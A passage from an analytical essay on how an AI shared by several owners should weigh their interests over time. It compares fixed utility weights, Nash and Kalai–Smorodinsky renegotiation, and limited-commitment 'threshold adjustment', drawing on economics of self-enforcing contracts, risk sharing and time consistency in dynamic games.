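where u_A and u_B are expected utilities and λ is at least 0 and less than 1. Giving the job to A scores λ, while the coin toss scores (1 + λ)/2, which is higher. If λ were 1, the formula would be the square of u_A + u_B and would rank options exactly as an equally weighted sum does. If λ is 0, it is twice the product of the utilities, which ranks options as the Nash rule does when the fallbacks are 0. The sum and the product are thus two ends of one family, and λ measures how little the owners care about spreading the chances.

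In reply to Diamond, Harsanyi asked why an official lottery should be any fairer than the lottery of birth and personal history that has already taken place. He also thought that preferring a coin toss led to absurdity, because the argument for the first toss seems to apply equally well after A has won it, so the AI would keep tossing forever. Epstein and Segal reply that once A has won, the two no longer have equal claims. To account for past chances, their formula gives less weight after a toss to whoever had the better prospects in the outcome that didn't happen, which is B if A won.

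The weights in this scheme change over time, but only so that the AI carries out its original plan. Diamond's objection therefore counts against weighted sums but doesn't support a new bargain after the toss. In a story by the economist Mark Machina, a mother tosses a coin to decide which of her children gets a treat. Abby wins, and Ben suggests tossing again because their mother evidently prefers a toss to simply giving Abby the treat, but she tells him that he had his chance.

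Experimental evidence suggests that many people would side with Ben. In *When Fair Isn't Fair*, Andreoni, Aydin and colleagues (2020) asked students to divide ten lottery tickets between two poor families in Kenya. A computer had already divided ten other tickets, often unevenly, and the family with the winning ticket would receive $10. If the computer had given eight tickets to the first family and two to the second, most students evened out the chances by giving two to the first and eight to the second. Some students then learned that the winning ticket was one of the ten they had divided, and they could change their split. Most commonly, students equalised the chances at the start and then switched to five tickets each.

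The switch undoes the original equality. If the computer gives all its tickets to the first family and the student plans to share out the others equally whenever one of them wins, the first family has a 75 percent chance of the prize. Committing to the first choice in advance would prevent this, and about 40 percent of the students strictly preferred to commit, while about 30 percent preferred to stay flexible. But the students who tended to switch were disproportionately among those who preferred flexibility, and Andreoni and colleagues suspect that many of those who committed did so to avoid answering twice. Many students who had to write down a plan beforehand asked for an equal reallocation if one of their tickets won. They seem to have followed a rule of treating everyone still in the running equally, whatever had happened earlier.

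This is close to what supporters of renegotiation believe, and it makes their view look less eccentric than the theorems do. It's weaker evidence about what jointly owned AIs should do, because the students were dividing someone else's money and had promised nothing to either family. Suppose B agreed to lose on heads in return for winning on tails. If the coin lands on tails, B can object that an equal split breaks the agreement, and neither Kenyan family could have made that objection.

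### Multiplying utilities instead of adding them

The AI alignment researcher Scott Garrabrant defends combining people's utilities by multiplying them, as the Nash rule does, mainly because adding them requires a common scale. If Cookie Monster reports an enormous utility for every cookie, an AI that adds utilities will spend nearly everything on cookies. A rule that tries to help whoever is worst off will instead keep spending on Oscar the Grouch, whose utility hardly rises whatever anyone does for him. With multiplication, changing the scale of one person's utilities doesn't change which option has the highest product, though the rule still needs a zero point for each person, which in bargaining is the fallback.

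Multiplying utilities also favours compromise. Suppose A and B must divide $100 and each dollar is worth the same to its recipient as the last. The frontier is straight, so a weighted sum either gives all the money to one of them or ranks every split equally. The product of the two amounts is largest at $50 each. If the owners want A to count for more, they can raise A's utility to the power 0.6 and B's to the power 0.4 before multiplying, and A will get $60. *The Nash solution is more utilitarian than egalitarian* contains proofs that the Nash rule balances maximising the sum against equalising gains, with more emphasis on the sum.

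Garrabrant accepts that this approach violates the independence axiom. He imagines a married couple, Alice and Bob, deciding where to live. Alice prefers Atlanta and Bob prefers Boston, and there is an 80 percent chance that Bob will get a job in California, which he would like much more than either city. The following utilities fit the story.

| | Atlanta | Boston | California |
|---|---|---|---|
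| Alice | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Bob | 1 | 4 | 10 |

If California were not a possibility, the couple would choose Boston, where the product of their utilities is 8, over Atlanta, where it is 3. But they must choose a plan before they know whether the California job will come through. A plan to move to California if possible and otherwise to Atlanta gives Alice an expected utility of 2.2 and Bob 8.2, with a product of about 18.0. With Boston as the second choice, Alice gets 2 and Bob 8.8, with a product of 17.6. So they choose Atlanta as the fallback, because Bob already does so well if the job comes through.

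If Bob doesn't get the job and the couple apply the product again, they will choose Boston. Garrabrant thinks they should move to Atlanta as planned, since their concern for fairness covers what might have happened as well as what did. His defence of multiplication therefore doesn't support renegotiation. The couple's plan is Pareto-optimal, and an AI with constant weights could carry it out. The argument for re-deriving the weights from the product needs the further premise that only the claims people have now should count. Perplexed came close to saying this, and many of the students acted on it.

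### Which changes give a principal a better claim

Suppose A and B each have a data centre and a fallback of 0.3, so both bargaining rules divide the AI's compute equally. If B's fallback then drops to 0, the Nash rule cuts B's share from 50 percent to 38 percent, whether B's data centre burned down, B sold it to pay for a party, or A sabotaged it. Most people would judge these three cases very differently. The fire leaves B in greater need, and if it gives B any moral claim, that claim is surely to a larger share.

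Need can also mean that a principal depends heavily on its first small amount of compute. Suppose B's utility changes from the square root of its share to the fourth root, so that B reaches half its maximum utility with 6 percent of the compute instead of 25 percent. The Nash rule then lowers B's share from one half to one third, and the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule lowers it to 38 percent. Fixed equal weights give B even less, 31 percent. In each case the AI gives more compute to A because B gains little beyond the first small amount.

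Contribution is a somewhat better reason to work the weights out again, but only if the contributor can withdraw what it contributed. Suppose A adds a second unit of compute to the shared pool. If A can't withdraw it, the fallbacks stay at 0 and each principal gets one unit, so B receives half of what A added. If A can withdraw it and use it alone, A's fallback is 1. The Nash rule then gives A 1.64 units and B 0.36, and the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule gives B 0.40. Both leave B with less than the half unit it had before A contributed. Neither result looks much like a reward in proportion to A's contribution.

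An exchange under the forum post *The Geometric Importance of Side Payments* shows how people try to separate contribution from luck. In the post's example, Alice and Bob find 100 tokens, which Alice can exchange for a cent each and Bob for $10 million each. The post recommends that Bob exchange them all and pay Alice half of the billion dollars. A commenter objected that this puts no value on Bob's ability. The author replied that Bob has his ability by luck and that both had to agree before anyone got the money. If Bob had paid a lot for the ability, the author would repay his costs first and split the rest. A bargaining rule cannot make this distinction by itself, because its inputs don't include how someone got an ability.

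Even a careful human judge may not always be able to tell merit from leverage. *On the evolutionary origins of equity* describes a model in which individuals choose whom to cooperate with, and the shares they agree on depend on what other partners they could find. A firm with sought-after engineers brings more to a joint project and also has better alternatives, so its owners can describe having those engineers as either merit or leverage.

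A new principal probably has the clearest claim to a change in the weights, but the rules don't determine how large the change should be. Suppose C joins A and B and brings a second unit of compute, which is useless to C without the shared AI. If all three fallbacks are 0, the Nash rule gives each of them two thirds of a unit. If A and B can each claim the half unit they already have as a fallback, they get eight ninths each and C gets two ninths. The owners therefore have to decide how much A and B are entitled to keep before they can apply the rule.

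### The charge that renegotiation rewards power

The philosopher John Rawls argued that giving people what their threats can secure is not a conception of justice at all. The arithmetic of bargaining gives his objection some force. *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions?? (3/2)*, another forum post, considers two parties who can pay each other money and who each choose what they will do if talks fail. If S is the most they could earn together, a rule that splits the surplus equally gives A

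d_A + (S − d_A − d_B)/2 = (S + d_A − d_B)/2

A gets 50 cents more for every dollar it adds to its own fallback or takes away from B's. Whether principals would bother to damage each other is a separate question. The moral objection applies even if A gets the opportunity to threaten by chance.

Some defenders respond by changing what counts as a fallback. *Justice as Optimific Bargaining* treats disagreement points as rights, which the parties choose so as to equalise their bargaining power. The forum post's author looks for "kinder fallback points" that depend less on threats. In the data centre example, the owners could agree that fire or sabotage will not lower either fallback below 0.3 in the AI's calculations. B would then keep its half in both cases. This version of renegotiation avoids much of Rawls's objection, though the owners need someone to investigate fires. It also doesn't stop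 a principal from leaving if its real fallback is better than the one in the calculation.

The economist Ken Binmore argues in *The Origins of Fair Play* (2007) that fairness evolved as a way of balancing power, not as a substitute for it. He compares human sharing with that of vampire bats, which die if they go several nights without blood and which feed hungry roostmates that have fed them before. This sharing is a kind of mutual insurance, and it lasts because a bat that refuses to share risks going hungry later. As *Contractualist Moral Cognition* summarises the theory, fairness norms help people choose among arrangements that are already stable and efficient. Binmore expects the norms of any well-established society to respond to need, ability, effort and social status, but he thinks that reformers who ignore the distribution of power will fail.

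In Binmore's theory, the right formula depends on who enforces the deal. If an outside agency can hold people to the deal they would have made without knowing who they would be, they maximise a weighted sum. If there is no outside enforcer, they share gains over the status quo in fixed proportions. His theory therefore supports something like fixed weights for an AI whose owners cannot back out. It doesn't support the Nash rule in either case, but it explains why owners who are free to leave would care about the status quo.

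Binmore was describing how people settle small matters, such as who goes through a door first, and he says our sense of fairness did not evolve for problems on the scale of a nation state. Two governments sharing an AI is a very different case from the ones he had in mind. His account may also explain why the powerful get more without justifying it.

Even as a practical matter, the need to keep powerful principals cooperating does not justify giving them as much as the bargaining rules do. When A's fallback rises from 0 to 0.3, A still does better by staying, because fixed equal weights give it a utility of 0.707, more than twice what it could get alone. So neither Binmore's argument nor Perplexed's explains why the AI should raise A's utility to 0.786 at B's expense. If A's fallback rose to 0.8, A would do better by leaving, and B would have to offer it more or lose its cooperation.

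## The case for changing weights only when a principal would otherwise leave

Suppose A buys a large data centre and its fallback rises from 0 to 0.8, while B's stays at 0. Fixed equal weights give each principal a utility of 0.707, so A leaves and gets 0.8 alone, while B gets nothing. The AI could have kept A by giving it 64 percent of the compute, which is worth exactly 0.8 to A and leaves B with 0.6. Threshold adjustment raises A's weight from 0.5 to 0.57, just enough to produce this split.

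The table compares the policies. The last column shows what each principal would expect beforehand if the data centre were equally likely to go to either of the two.

| Policy | A's utility | B's utility | Weight on A | Expected utility beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed equal weights, A leaves | 0.800 | 0 | none | 0.400 |
| Threshold adjustment | 0.800 | 0.600 | 0.57 | 0.700 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky rule | 0.926 | 0.378 | 0.71 | 0.652 |
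| Nash rule | 0.935 | 0.355 | 0.72 | 0.645 |
| Fixed equal weights, if A could not leave | 0.707 | 0.707 | 0.50 | 0.707 |

Once A has the data centre, it would like the AI to apply the Nash rule. Before then, both principals would choose threshold adjustment over either bargaining rule, and it leaves them only about 1 percent worse off than equal weights would if neither could leave.

Economists call this middle policy limited commitment. Chiappori, Theloudis and colleagues (2026), in *Commitment and the dynamics of household labor supply*, apply the idea to married couples. They call fixed weights full commitment, and weights that the spouses bargain over again in every period no commitment. (Data from 15 European countries mostly fit limited commitment.)

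Threshold adjustment gives the same result as fixed weights in the earlier examples where A's fallback rose to 0.3 or a law limited B's use of compute, because neither principal would have left. B also keeps its half of the compute if A sabotages B's data centre or the data centre burns down.

### The updating rule

A participation constraint requires that a principal expect at least as much from staying as from leaving, counting everything from now on:

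expected utility from staying ≥ expected utility from leaving

Under limited commitment, the AI maximises the weighted sum of utilities subject to this constraint for every principal in every possible circumstance. A constraint binds when it holds with equality and the AI would have chosen differently without it.

The usual way to solve such a problem attaches a number to each constraint, called a Lagrange multiplier. It measures how much the weighted total would rise, per unit, if the principal's fallback were slightly lower. If the constraint doesn't bind, the multiplier is 0. Marcet and Marimon (2009), in *Recursive Contracts*, show that the AI can simply add the multiplier to the principal's weight:

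w_i(today) = w_i(yesterday) + ν_i(today)

where ν_i is the multiplier on principal i's constraint. Dividing by the total makes the weights add up to 1 again.

In the data centre example, the AI maximises 0.5·u_A + 0.5·u_B subject to u_A ≥ 0.8. Near the outcome (0.8, 0.6), each extra unit of utility for A reduces B's utility by four thirds of a unit, so the weighted total falls by 0.5 × (4/3 − 1), or one sixth. Adding this amount, the constraint's multiplier, to A's weight raises it to 0.667 while B's stays at 0.5, and dividing both by their sum, 1.167, gives 0.57 and 0.43. An AI that maximised the sum with these weights and ignored the constraint would give A 64 percent of the compute.

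The higher weight stays in place after the temptation to leave has passed. Suppose the AI will run for ten years and a rival offers A a utility of 0.8 a year for all ten, provided A accepts now. If A counts every year equally, leaving is worth 8 and staying under equal weights is worth 7.07. If the AI gave A all the compute in the first year and then returned to equal weights, A would get only 7.36 and would still leave. With a weight of 0.57 in all ten years, A gets 8 and B gets 6. The rival's offer lapses after the first year, but A turned it down because the AI had promised to keep the higher weight.

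B also gives up less when the increase is spread over many years, because both principals have diminishing returns. Marcet and Marimon make the same point about consumption, and in the published version of their paper (2019) they describe the running total of multipliers as a summary of previous commitments. An AI carries out those commitments by using the updated weights, and would break them if it went back to its original weights each year.

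Weights cannot always record exactly what the AI has promised, because on a straight stretch of the frontier, as in Steinerberger's worst case, the same weights fit many different outcomes. *Recursive Contracts, Lotteries and Weakly Concave Pareto Sets* extends the method to such cases by tracking both the weights and the result of a lottery at the end of each period.

### Wage contracts without a court

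Thomas and Worrall (1988) were the first economists to analyse a problem of this type, in *Self-Enforcing Wage Contracts*. In their model, a worker dislikes risk and a firm doesn't mind it, so both can gain if the firm pays a steady wage. But either of them can break the contract at no cost and trade at the market wage, which fluctuates. Thomas and Worrall found that there is an interval of contract wages around each market wage. If last year's contract wage lies inside the current interval, it stays the same; otherwise it moves to the nearest end.

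The same rule works for the AI's weights. If A could get 0.8 a year elsewhere, B could get nothing and nobody expects further changes, any weight on A from 0.57 to 1 will keep both principals. If B later gets an offer of 0.8 and A no longer has one, the interval runs from 0 to 0.43. A's weight, if it started at 0.5, would rise to 0.57 and later fall to 0.43. Better fallbacks narrow the interval. If both principals could get 0.7 elsewhere, A's weight has to be between 0.495 and 0.505. If both could get 0.8, no division of the compute would satisfy them and they should part.

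Thomas and Worrall's later survey, *Limited Commitment Models of the Labor Market* (2007), gives a short argument for moving the wage as little as possible. Suppose a contract cuts the worker's wage next year even though the firm would stay without the cut. The firm could pay slightly less this year and slightly more next year, leaving the worker equally well off. An extra dollar is worth more to the worker in the year with the lower wage, so the firm would save money, and the original contract was not the best available. A wage should therefore fall only if the firm would otherwise leave, and rise only if the worker would.

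The evidence from real wages is mixed. Thomas and Worrall describe a study by the economist Macis of Italian manufacturing workers, whose current wages depended on the unemployment rate when they were hired and on the lowest and highest rates since. That fits the model, because low unemployment helps workers who threaten to leave and high unemployment helps firms. But research in the United States found weaker evidence that the highest rate mattered, and research in Britain found either no clear effect or one mostly opposite to the model's prediction.

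### Sharing luck when no one can enforce the deal

Kocherlakota (1993), in *Efficient Bilateral Risk Sharing without Commitment*, considered two people who dislike risk and whose incomes vary from year to year. Each would like the other's help in bad years, but no outside agency can make either pay.

One of his examples has the same square-root utility as the compute example. Each year a fair coin decides which of two people gets the whole income, and each person values next year's utility at half of this year's. They can't sustain an equal split, because for the lucky person sharing equally for ever is worth 1.414, while keeping everything this year and being alone afterwards is worth 1.5.

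The best arrangement they can sustain gives 64 percent to the lucky person and 36 percent to the other, for utilities of 0.8 and 0.6. The lucky person gets 0.8 now and expects 0.7 from the future, for a total of 1.5, the same as from leaving. The average utility is 0.7 a year, compared with 0.707 for the equal split and 0.5 without any sharing. If the two applied the Nash rule every year and expected to keep doing so, the lucky person would keep about 95 percent and the average would be about 0.60. More patient people, who value next year's utility at 59 percent or more of this year's, could sustain an equal split.

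Kocherlakota (1996), in *Implications of Efficient Risk Sharing without Commitment*, proved that if two people can sustain some division that insures them fully, every efficient agreement eventually settles on such a division. If they can't, their shares fluctuate forever, and the long-run pattern doesn't depend on the terms they started with. Only people who care enough about the future reach full insurance in the long run. Kocherlakota assumed that each year's luck is independent of the last, but Foss, Shneer and colleagues (2014), in *Stochastic Stability of Monotone Economies in Regenerative Environments*, extended the convergence result to incomes that are correlated over time.

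This makes the bargain at deployment less important. If A and B keep receiving good offers from elsewhere, the weights they negotiated at the start will eventually stop affecting what the AI does.

In *Informal Insurance Arrangements with Limited Commitment*, Ligon, Thomas and Worrall (2002) applied the theory to villages where households help one another without legal contracts. They proved the interval rule for quite general patterns of household income. They also showed that when a constraint binds, what happens afterwards depends only on current circumstances. In the AI example, A's weight falls to 0.43 when B gets its offer, whether it was 0.57 or 0.9 before.

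In one of their examples, two households each have a one in ten chance every year of losing half their income. If the households value next year's utility at more than 96.5 percent of this year's, full insurance is possible in the long run. If they value it at less than 85.5 percent, neither will ever help the other. Between those values, help works much like a loan. The household that suffers a loss receives a transfer and then makes repayments until one of the two suffers another loss.

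Ligon and colleagues compared this arrangement with an earlier model by Coate and Ravallion, in which the households go back to their original terms as soon as they can. The earlier model provides less insurance, because a household can't promise part of its future income in return for help today. But repayment can have odd results, such as a low-income household having to pay a medium-income neighbour because it still owes for last year's help. In data from three Indian villages, the model with repayments predicted consumption better than full insurance did, although wealthier households consumed less than the model predicted.

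These models usually assume that a party that breaks the agreement is on its own forever. That threat may not be believable, since the remaining party would also lose by refusing to cooperate again. Ligon and colleagues answer that the parties can instead move to the efficient agreement that gives the offender as little as possible, leaving it no better off than it would be alone. The other party then gets the most it can from the relationship, so it has no reason to forgive.

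With three or more principals, everyone who isn't about to leave gives up some weight to keep someone who is. If A, B and C each have a weight of one third and the AI has to raise C's to 0.4, A and B both drop to 0.3. However, A and B might leave together and share a smaller AI, even if neither would leave alone. Bold shows in *Implications of Endogenous Group Formation for Efficient Risk-Sharing* that the updating rule changes when groups can do this. What a member needs to stay then depends partly on the current incomes of others who are also tempted to leave.

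### What people do when one side can leave

Experiments suggest that people often bargain in a similar way. In *An Outside Option Experiment*, Binmore, Shaked and Sutton (1989) objected to the common practice of treating whatever a bargainer could get elsewhere as the disagreement point in the Nash rule. Their analysis predicts that an outside alternative will not affect the deal unless the bargainer would otherwise take it, and this prediction performed well in their experiment.

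*On the empirical validity of axioms in unstructured bargaining* (Navarro and Veszteg, 2020) tested several bargaining rules on 210 people in Paris and Tokyo. Each pair had five minutes to divide 150 virtual hens, whose eggs earned them real money. On average, the "deal-me-out" rule came closest to the agreements they reached. It splits the money equally unless someone would do better without a deal, in which case that person gets just enough to accept. The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky rules performed poorly.

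The most common agreement was an equal split, and many pairs chose it even when one person would have earned more by refusing. They rarely did so when it would have cost that person 62 percent or more of the disagreement payoff. An AI that changes weights as soon as a better offer appears may therefore concede more than some principals would insist on. The bargainers in the experiment also had a common scale, because they could see how much money each would earn. Principals with different aims have no such scale, so "equal" has to mean the weights they agreed on at deployment.

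### The case for the policy, and its costs

The main argument for threshold adjustment is that it is second-best efficient, as Chiappori and colleagues call it, when principals are free to leave. No other plan that satisfies every principal's participation constraint could make one of them better off without making another worse off. The AI departs from the original plan only when it would otherwise lose a principal's cooperation. Threshold adjustment also answers the complaint by Perplexed, Armstrong's critic, that fixed weights can leave someone with no reason to cooperate except an old promise.

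A supporter of fixed weights can point out that the principals lose insurance when the weights change. In the data centre example, each could have had 0.707 for certain, but one gets 0.8 and the other 0.6. The loss is small there and much larger for the village households whose impatience rules out any mutual help. If the owners could make departure impossible, or penalise it heavily enough, they would do better to keep the original weights. Ligon and colleagues prove that sufficiently large penalties for leaving make full insurance possible.

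The policy still rewards power, because A's weight rises when A can leave. Rawls's objection to rewarding threats applies whether the reward is large or small. A's fallback doesn't affect what A gets while it is below 0.707, but above that level every increase in the fallback raises A's utility by the same amount, at B's expense. A principal might therefore try to build a credible exit.

Supporters of renegotiation complain instead that threshold adjustment does too little. If A negotiated 62 percent of the compute because of a data centre that is now obsolete, it keeps that share as long as B has no better alternative to staying, however strong B's argument for a change.

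A may also object when its fallback rises to 0.8, because cooperation then adds 0.6 to B's utility and nothing to A's. Either bargaining rule would give A part of the gain. B can reply that A agreed to equal weights when neither knew who would have the better fallback, and that A already gets more than it would under those weights.

Giving A exactly enough to stay is also risky in practice. If the AI gives A 0.8 and A could actually get 0.81 elsewhere, A leaves and B loses 0.6. If the AI added a small margin and gave A 0.82, B would lose only about 0.03, though the AI would then be moving the weights slightly further than it should under the theory.

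Private information causes a harder problem. In *Outside Options and the Limiting Distribution of Power in Repeated Decision Taking*, Caro Burnett and Carrasco study two parties who repeatedly make a joint decision, can't pay each other, and privately know which option they prefer. An efficient scheme discourages exaggeration by letting a party have more influence today only if it accepts less later. But a party that can leave will give up only so much later influence, so the outcome is not fully efficient, however patient the two are. If neither party can leave, one of them eventually takes control for good, and if only one can leave, that party does. If both can leave, influence keeps shifting between them.

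## Whether re-derived weights undo the AI's own plans

Weights that the AI works out afresh can make it abandon its plan even when everything happens as expected. Suppose the AI has two divisible jobs to do for A and B, one in each of two periods. The first job is worth 10 to A or 1 to B, and the second is worth 1 to A or 10 to B. Everyone knows this from the start, both fallbacks are 0, and a principal's utility is the total it gets from the two jobs. (These are the numbers of the coin example, with two periods in place of heads and tails.)

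The Nash rule, applied to the whole plan, gives the first job to A and the second to B. Each principal gets 10, and the implied weights are equal. Once the AI has done the first job for A, the feasible set has changed, and an AI with re-derived weights applies the rule again to the second job. If A's share of that job is s, the gains still to come are s for A and 10(1 − s) for B. Their product is largest when s is 1/2, so A ends up with 10.5 and B with 5. The weight on A has risen from 1/2 to 10/11.

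Perplexed defended renegotiation by saying that new information may call for a new bargain, but nobody has learned anything here. The AI has only carried out the first half of its own plan. A also has no special claim to the extra half. If B's job had come first, B would have ended up with 10.5 and A with 5.

B can see this coming and will want something for it in period 1.

| How the AI applies the Nash rule | A's total | B's total |
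|---|---|---|
| Once, to the whole plan | 10 | 10 |
| Again in period 2, which nobody foresaw | 10.5 | 5 |
| In each period, with foresight, if a failed deal costs only that period | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| In each period, with foresight, if a failed deal ends cooperation for good | 10.5 | 5 |

In the third row, both principals know that period 2 will bring A 0.5 and B 5 whatever they do now. Those amounts are in both the fallbacks and the totals, so they cancel out of the gains, and the rule divides the first job as if it were the only one. A gets 5 from it and B gets 0.5. A would promise B the whole second job in return for the whole first job, but B can't rely on that promise if the AI will recompute the weights.

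In the fourth row, B would lose its 5 from period 2 if it refused a deal in period 1. That weakens B so much that the rule gives A the whole first job.

After the surprise in the second row, the outcome is still Pareto-optimal, although the AI has moved utility from B to A at a poor rate of exchange. The outcome in the third row is wasteful because each principal gets 45 percent less than the original plan offered.

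### Why a sum keeps to its plan and a product may not

With fixed weights, the AI chooses s in period 2 to maximise

w_A·(10 + s) + w_B·10(1 − s)

The 10 that A already has adds the same amount to every option, so it can't affect the choice. An AI that maximises a weighted sum can forget the past and still finish what it started. (Different discount rates can upset this, which is a separate problem.)

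In a product, the past doesn't drop out. The original plan maximised the product of the principals' totals, which in period 2 is

(10 + s) × 10(1 − s)

This is largest when s is 0, so B should get the whole job. The re-derived rule instead maximises s × 10(1 − s), as though A had received nothing so far. Under the Nash rule, a principal's implied weight is inversely proportional to its gain, so leaving out A's 10 makes A's weight far too large.

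An obvious repair is to make the rule multiply the principals' total gains, past and future. This restores the plan in this example and whenever chance plays no part and the rule keeps the original fallbacks. After the first job, the totals the AI can still reach are a subset of those it could reach at the start, and they include the planned outcome. Under Nash's condition, removing unchosen options doesn't change the choice, so the rule must choose the planned outcome again.

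The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule doesn't satisfy that condition, and remembering what A has received only partly fixes the problem. Applied to the whole plan, the rule also gives each principal 10, because each has a best possible total of 11. Once A has received the first job, B's best possible total falls to 10, while A's is still 11. To give both the same fraction of their best totals, the AI must give A one twelfth of the second job, which brings the totals to about 10.08 for A and 9.17 for B. This departs from the plan much less than giving A half the job would, but to keep to the plan the AI would have to remember B's original best total as well as what A has received.

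### Why memory fails when the plan turns on chance

In the coin example, the AI divides a single job after the toss. If the coin lands heads, neither principal has received anything yet, so there are no past gains to count and the rule splits the job as before. Before the toss, B was willing to go without on heads because its expected utility included the 10 it would get on tails. B hasn't received that 10, so a record of past gains doesn't include it.

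Adding more tosses doesn't help. Suppose there are two jobs, each with its own coin toss, and the best plan gives each job to whoever values it at 10. Each principal then expects 10 in total. The AI follows this plan for the first job, the coin lands heads, and A gets 10. If the second coin also lands heads, a Nash rule with memory compensates B for A's earlier gain by giving B the second job, which is worth 10 to A but only 1 to B. Averaged over all outcomes of the two tosses, each principal now expects 7.75. A rule without memory, which would split the second job equally, also gives each of them an expected 7.75.

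The problem can arise within a single decision. In *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019) apply the Nash rule to a person who is unsure which moral theory is true, treating the theories as the bargainers. Their example is a donor, James, torn between a theory that favours fighting poverty and one that favours animal welfare. Suppose he finds them equally likely and, according to each theory, every pound does as much good as the last. The Nash rule is then indifferent between splitting his budget equally and tossing a coin for all of it. But if he tosses the coin and applies the rule again before sending the money, the rule rejects the result of the toss, because one theory would get nothing. It now requires him to split the budget or toss again.

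A longer memory would solve this. In the coin example, if the coin lands heads, the AI could multiply the expected utilities the principals had before the toss, holding fixed what it would have done on tails. If A's share is s, A's expected utility is 5s and B's is (11 − s)/2, and the product is largest when A gets the whole job. Epstein and Segal's formula accounts for lost prospects in a similar way, and so does Garrabrant's couple when they move to Atlanta as planned. But an AI with this kind of memory is working out the original plan again rather than renegotiating, and it could do that with less computation by storing the original weights.

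### One decision at a time, or all together

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt found that the Nash rule can give different answers depending on whether someone takes two decisions separately or together, even if no time passes between them. In their example, Jenny must either kill one person or let two die. She must also give a million dollars either to reducing the risk of human extinction or to helping local homeless people. She gives equal credence to a utilitarian theory and a common-sense theory. The utilitarian theory slightly favours killing the one and strongly favours work on extinction. The common-sense theory slightly favours helping the homeless and strongly opposes killing. The table gives the value of each combination under the utilitarian theory, then under the common-sense one.

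| | Kill one | Let two die |
|---|---|---|
| Donate to reduce extinction risk | 10, −10 | 9, 9 |
| Donate to local homeless people | −9, −9 | −10, 10 |

If the theories bargain over both decisions together, with fallbacks of −10 each, the Nash rule selects (9, 9), and each theory concedes the decision it cares less about. If they bargain over each decision separately, Jenny tosses a fair coin for each under the same rule. All four combinations are equally likely, so the expected result is (0, 0), much worse for both theories.

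The Nash rule ignores the scale of each party's utility, so applying it to one decision alone can't distinguish a party that cares a lot about that decision from one that cares a little. That requires a comparison with the party's other decisions, which fixed weights preserve. In Jenny's case, letting two die lowers the utilitarian theory's utility by 1 and raises the common-sense theory's by 19. In the donation decision, the two theories' changes are swapped. Any constant weight between 0.05 and 0.95 on the utilitarian theory leads to (9, 9), whether she makes the decisions together or separately.

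Greaves and Cotton-Barratt regard this as a serious fault in the bargaining approach. Nobody can put every decision of a lifetime into one bargain, so people have to bargain over smaller groups of decisions, with no principled way to choose the groups. This is one reason Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively prefer maximising a weighted sum across moral theories.

The philosopher Michael Plant is less worried. In *Wheeling and dealing* (2022), he imagines a student who is 40 percent confident that reducing existential risk matters most and 60 percent confident that alleviating poverty does. Bargaining over the career alone would suggest spending 40 percent of it on AI safety and 60 percent in international development, which would probably lead to little success in either. If the student bargains over career and donations together, the career can go to one cause and most of the donations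 to the other. Plant accepts that the widest bargain is the right one in principle. He takes the difficulty of carrying it out as a reminder that planning a life is complicated, even for people with no moral doubts.

This reply is fair as long as all the decisions are still open. The student can trade the career against the donations because neither has happened yet. By period 2 of the two-job example, A has already had the first job, so it can no longer be traded. An AI that re-derives its weights from future gains alone therefore ends up with the narrow bargain however much computing power it has. For this kind of AI, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's objection is about the rule itself and not just about practical limits.

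### Bargaining in games that unfold over time

Mathematicians found the same inconsistency in differential games, in which several players continuously influence something that changes over time, such as a fish stock or pollution levels. In *Pareto-optimal Nash Equilibrium in Dynamic Games with Non-transferable Utility*, Petrosyan and Yeung credit Haurie's *A note on nonzero-sum differential games with bargaining solution* (1976) with the discovery that the Nash rule lacks dynamic consistency when applied directly to such a game.

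Petrosyan (2015), in *Time-consistency*, shows why re-derived weights can undo a plan, using a setting where all the payoffs come at the end. The players choose a path that maximises the product of their gains over what each could guarantee itself alone. By the halfway point, following that path has usually changed those guarantees, so applying the rule again picks a different destination. A record of past gains can't prevent this, because nobody has received anything yet.

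One of Petrosyan's examples has four players who take turns. The player whose turn it is can stop and secure 5 for itself, and if nobody stops they have 12 to share. At the start, only the first player can secure anything. The Nash rule gives that player 5 plus a quarter of the remaining 7, or 6.75, and gives each of the others 1.75. Once the first player has let its turn pass, the second player has the power to stop. Re-applied at that point, the rule gives the second player 6.75 and the first only 1.75. The first player would have done better to stop and take the 5. (Petrosyan uses another formula, the Shapley value, under which the first player's share drops from 6.75 to 1.58.)

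Another example from the lecture tests the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule. Two players push a point around a plane for two units of time, each at a speed of up to 1. The point starts 6 units east of a north–south line and 3 units north of an east–west road. The first player wants it to finish as far west as possible, and the second wants it as close to the road as possible. Either can cancel the other's push, so without an agreement the point stays where it is. Together they can move it up to 4 units. The first player could gain at most 4 and the second at most 3. The rule sets their gains in proportion to these maximums, so the point starts along a straight line that would gain them 3.2 and 2.4. Halfway there, the most they can still gain is 2 and 1.8, which is a different ratio. If the rule is applied again at that point, the path changes direction and the final gains are about 3.09 and 2.54.

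Petrosyan contrasts these rules with simply requiring Pareto-optimality. The rest of a Pareto-optimal plan is always Pareto-optimal, but if players switch midway to a different Pareto-optimal continuation, the plan as a whole may not be. In the two-job example, suppose the AI splits the first job equally and plans to give B all of the second, for totals of 5 and 10.5. That plan is Pareto-optimal, and so is any division of the second job considered by itself. But if the AI switches to an equal split of the second job, each principal gets a total of 5.5, when both could have had 10.

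#### Paying the players as they go

Petrosyan's remedy spreads the payments over time. Whenever a player's recalculated share is about to fall, the player receives the difference at once. With the Nash figures for the four players, the first would receive 5 for letting its turn pass, paid by the second, whose share is about to rise by 5. Later payments work the same way, and each player's total equals the amount set in the original bargain.

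Petrosyan and Yeung give a formula for a related aim, that no player should ever do better by leaving. Each player receives its gain from cooperation in equal instalments, plus whatever value its fallback of going alone loses as time runs out. Suppose cooperation is worth 12 to a player over four years and going alone is worth 8, or 2 a year. The gain of 4 comes to 1 a year and the fallback loses 2 a year, so the player receives 3 a year. After two years, it would get 6 more by staying and only 4 by leaving.

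Both methods need someone who can advance or hold back payoffs. Companies that share an AI's profits could do this fairly easily. A household whose members want different things from a robot, or two states that disagree about what the AI should do, may have nothing suitable to advance or hold back.

#### Two meanings of time consistency

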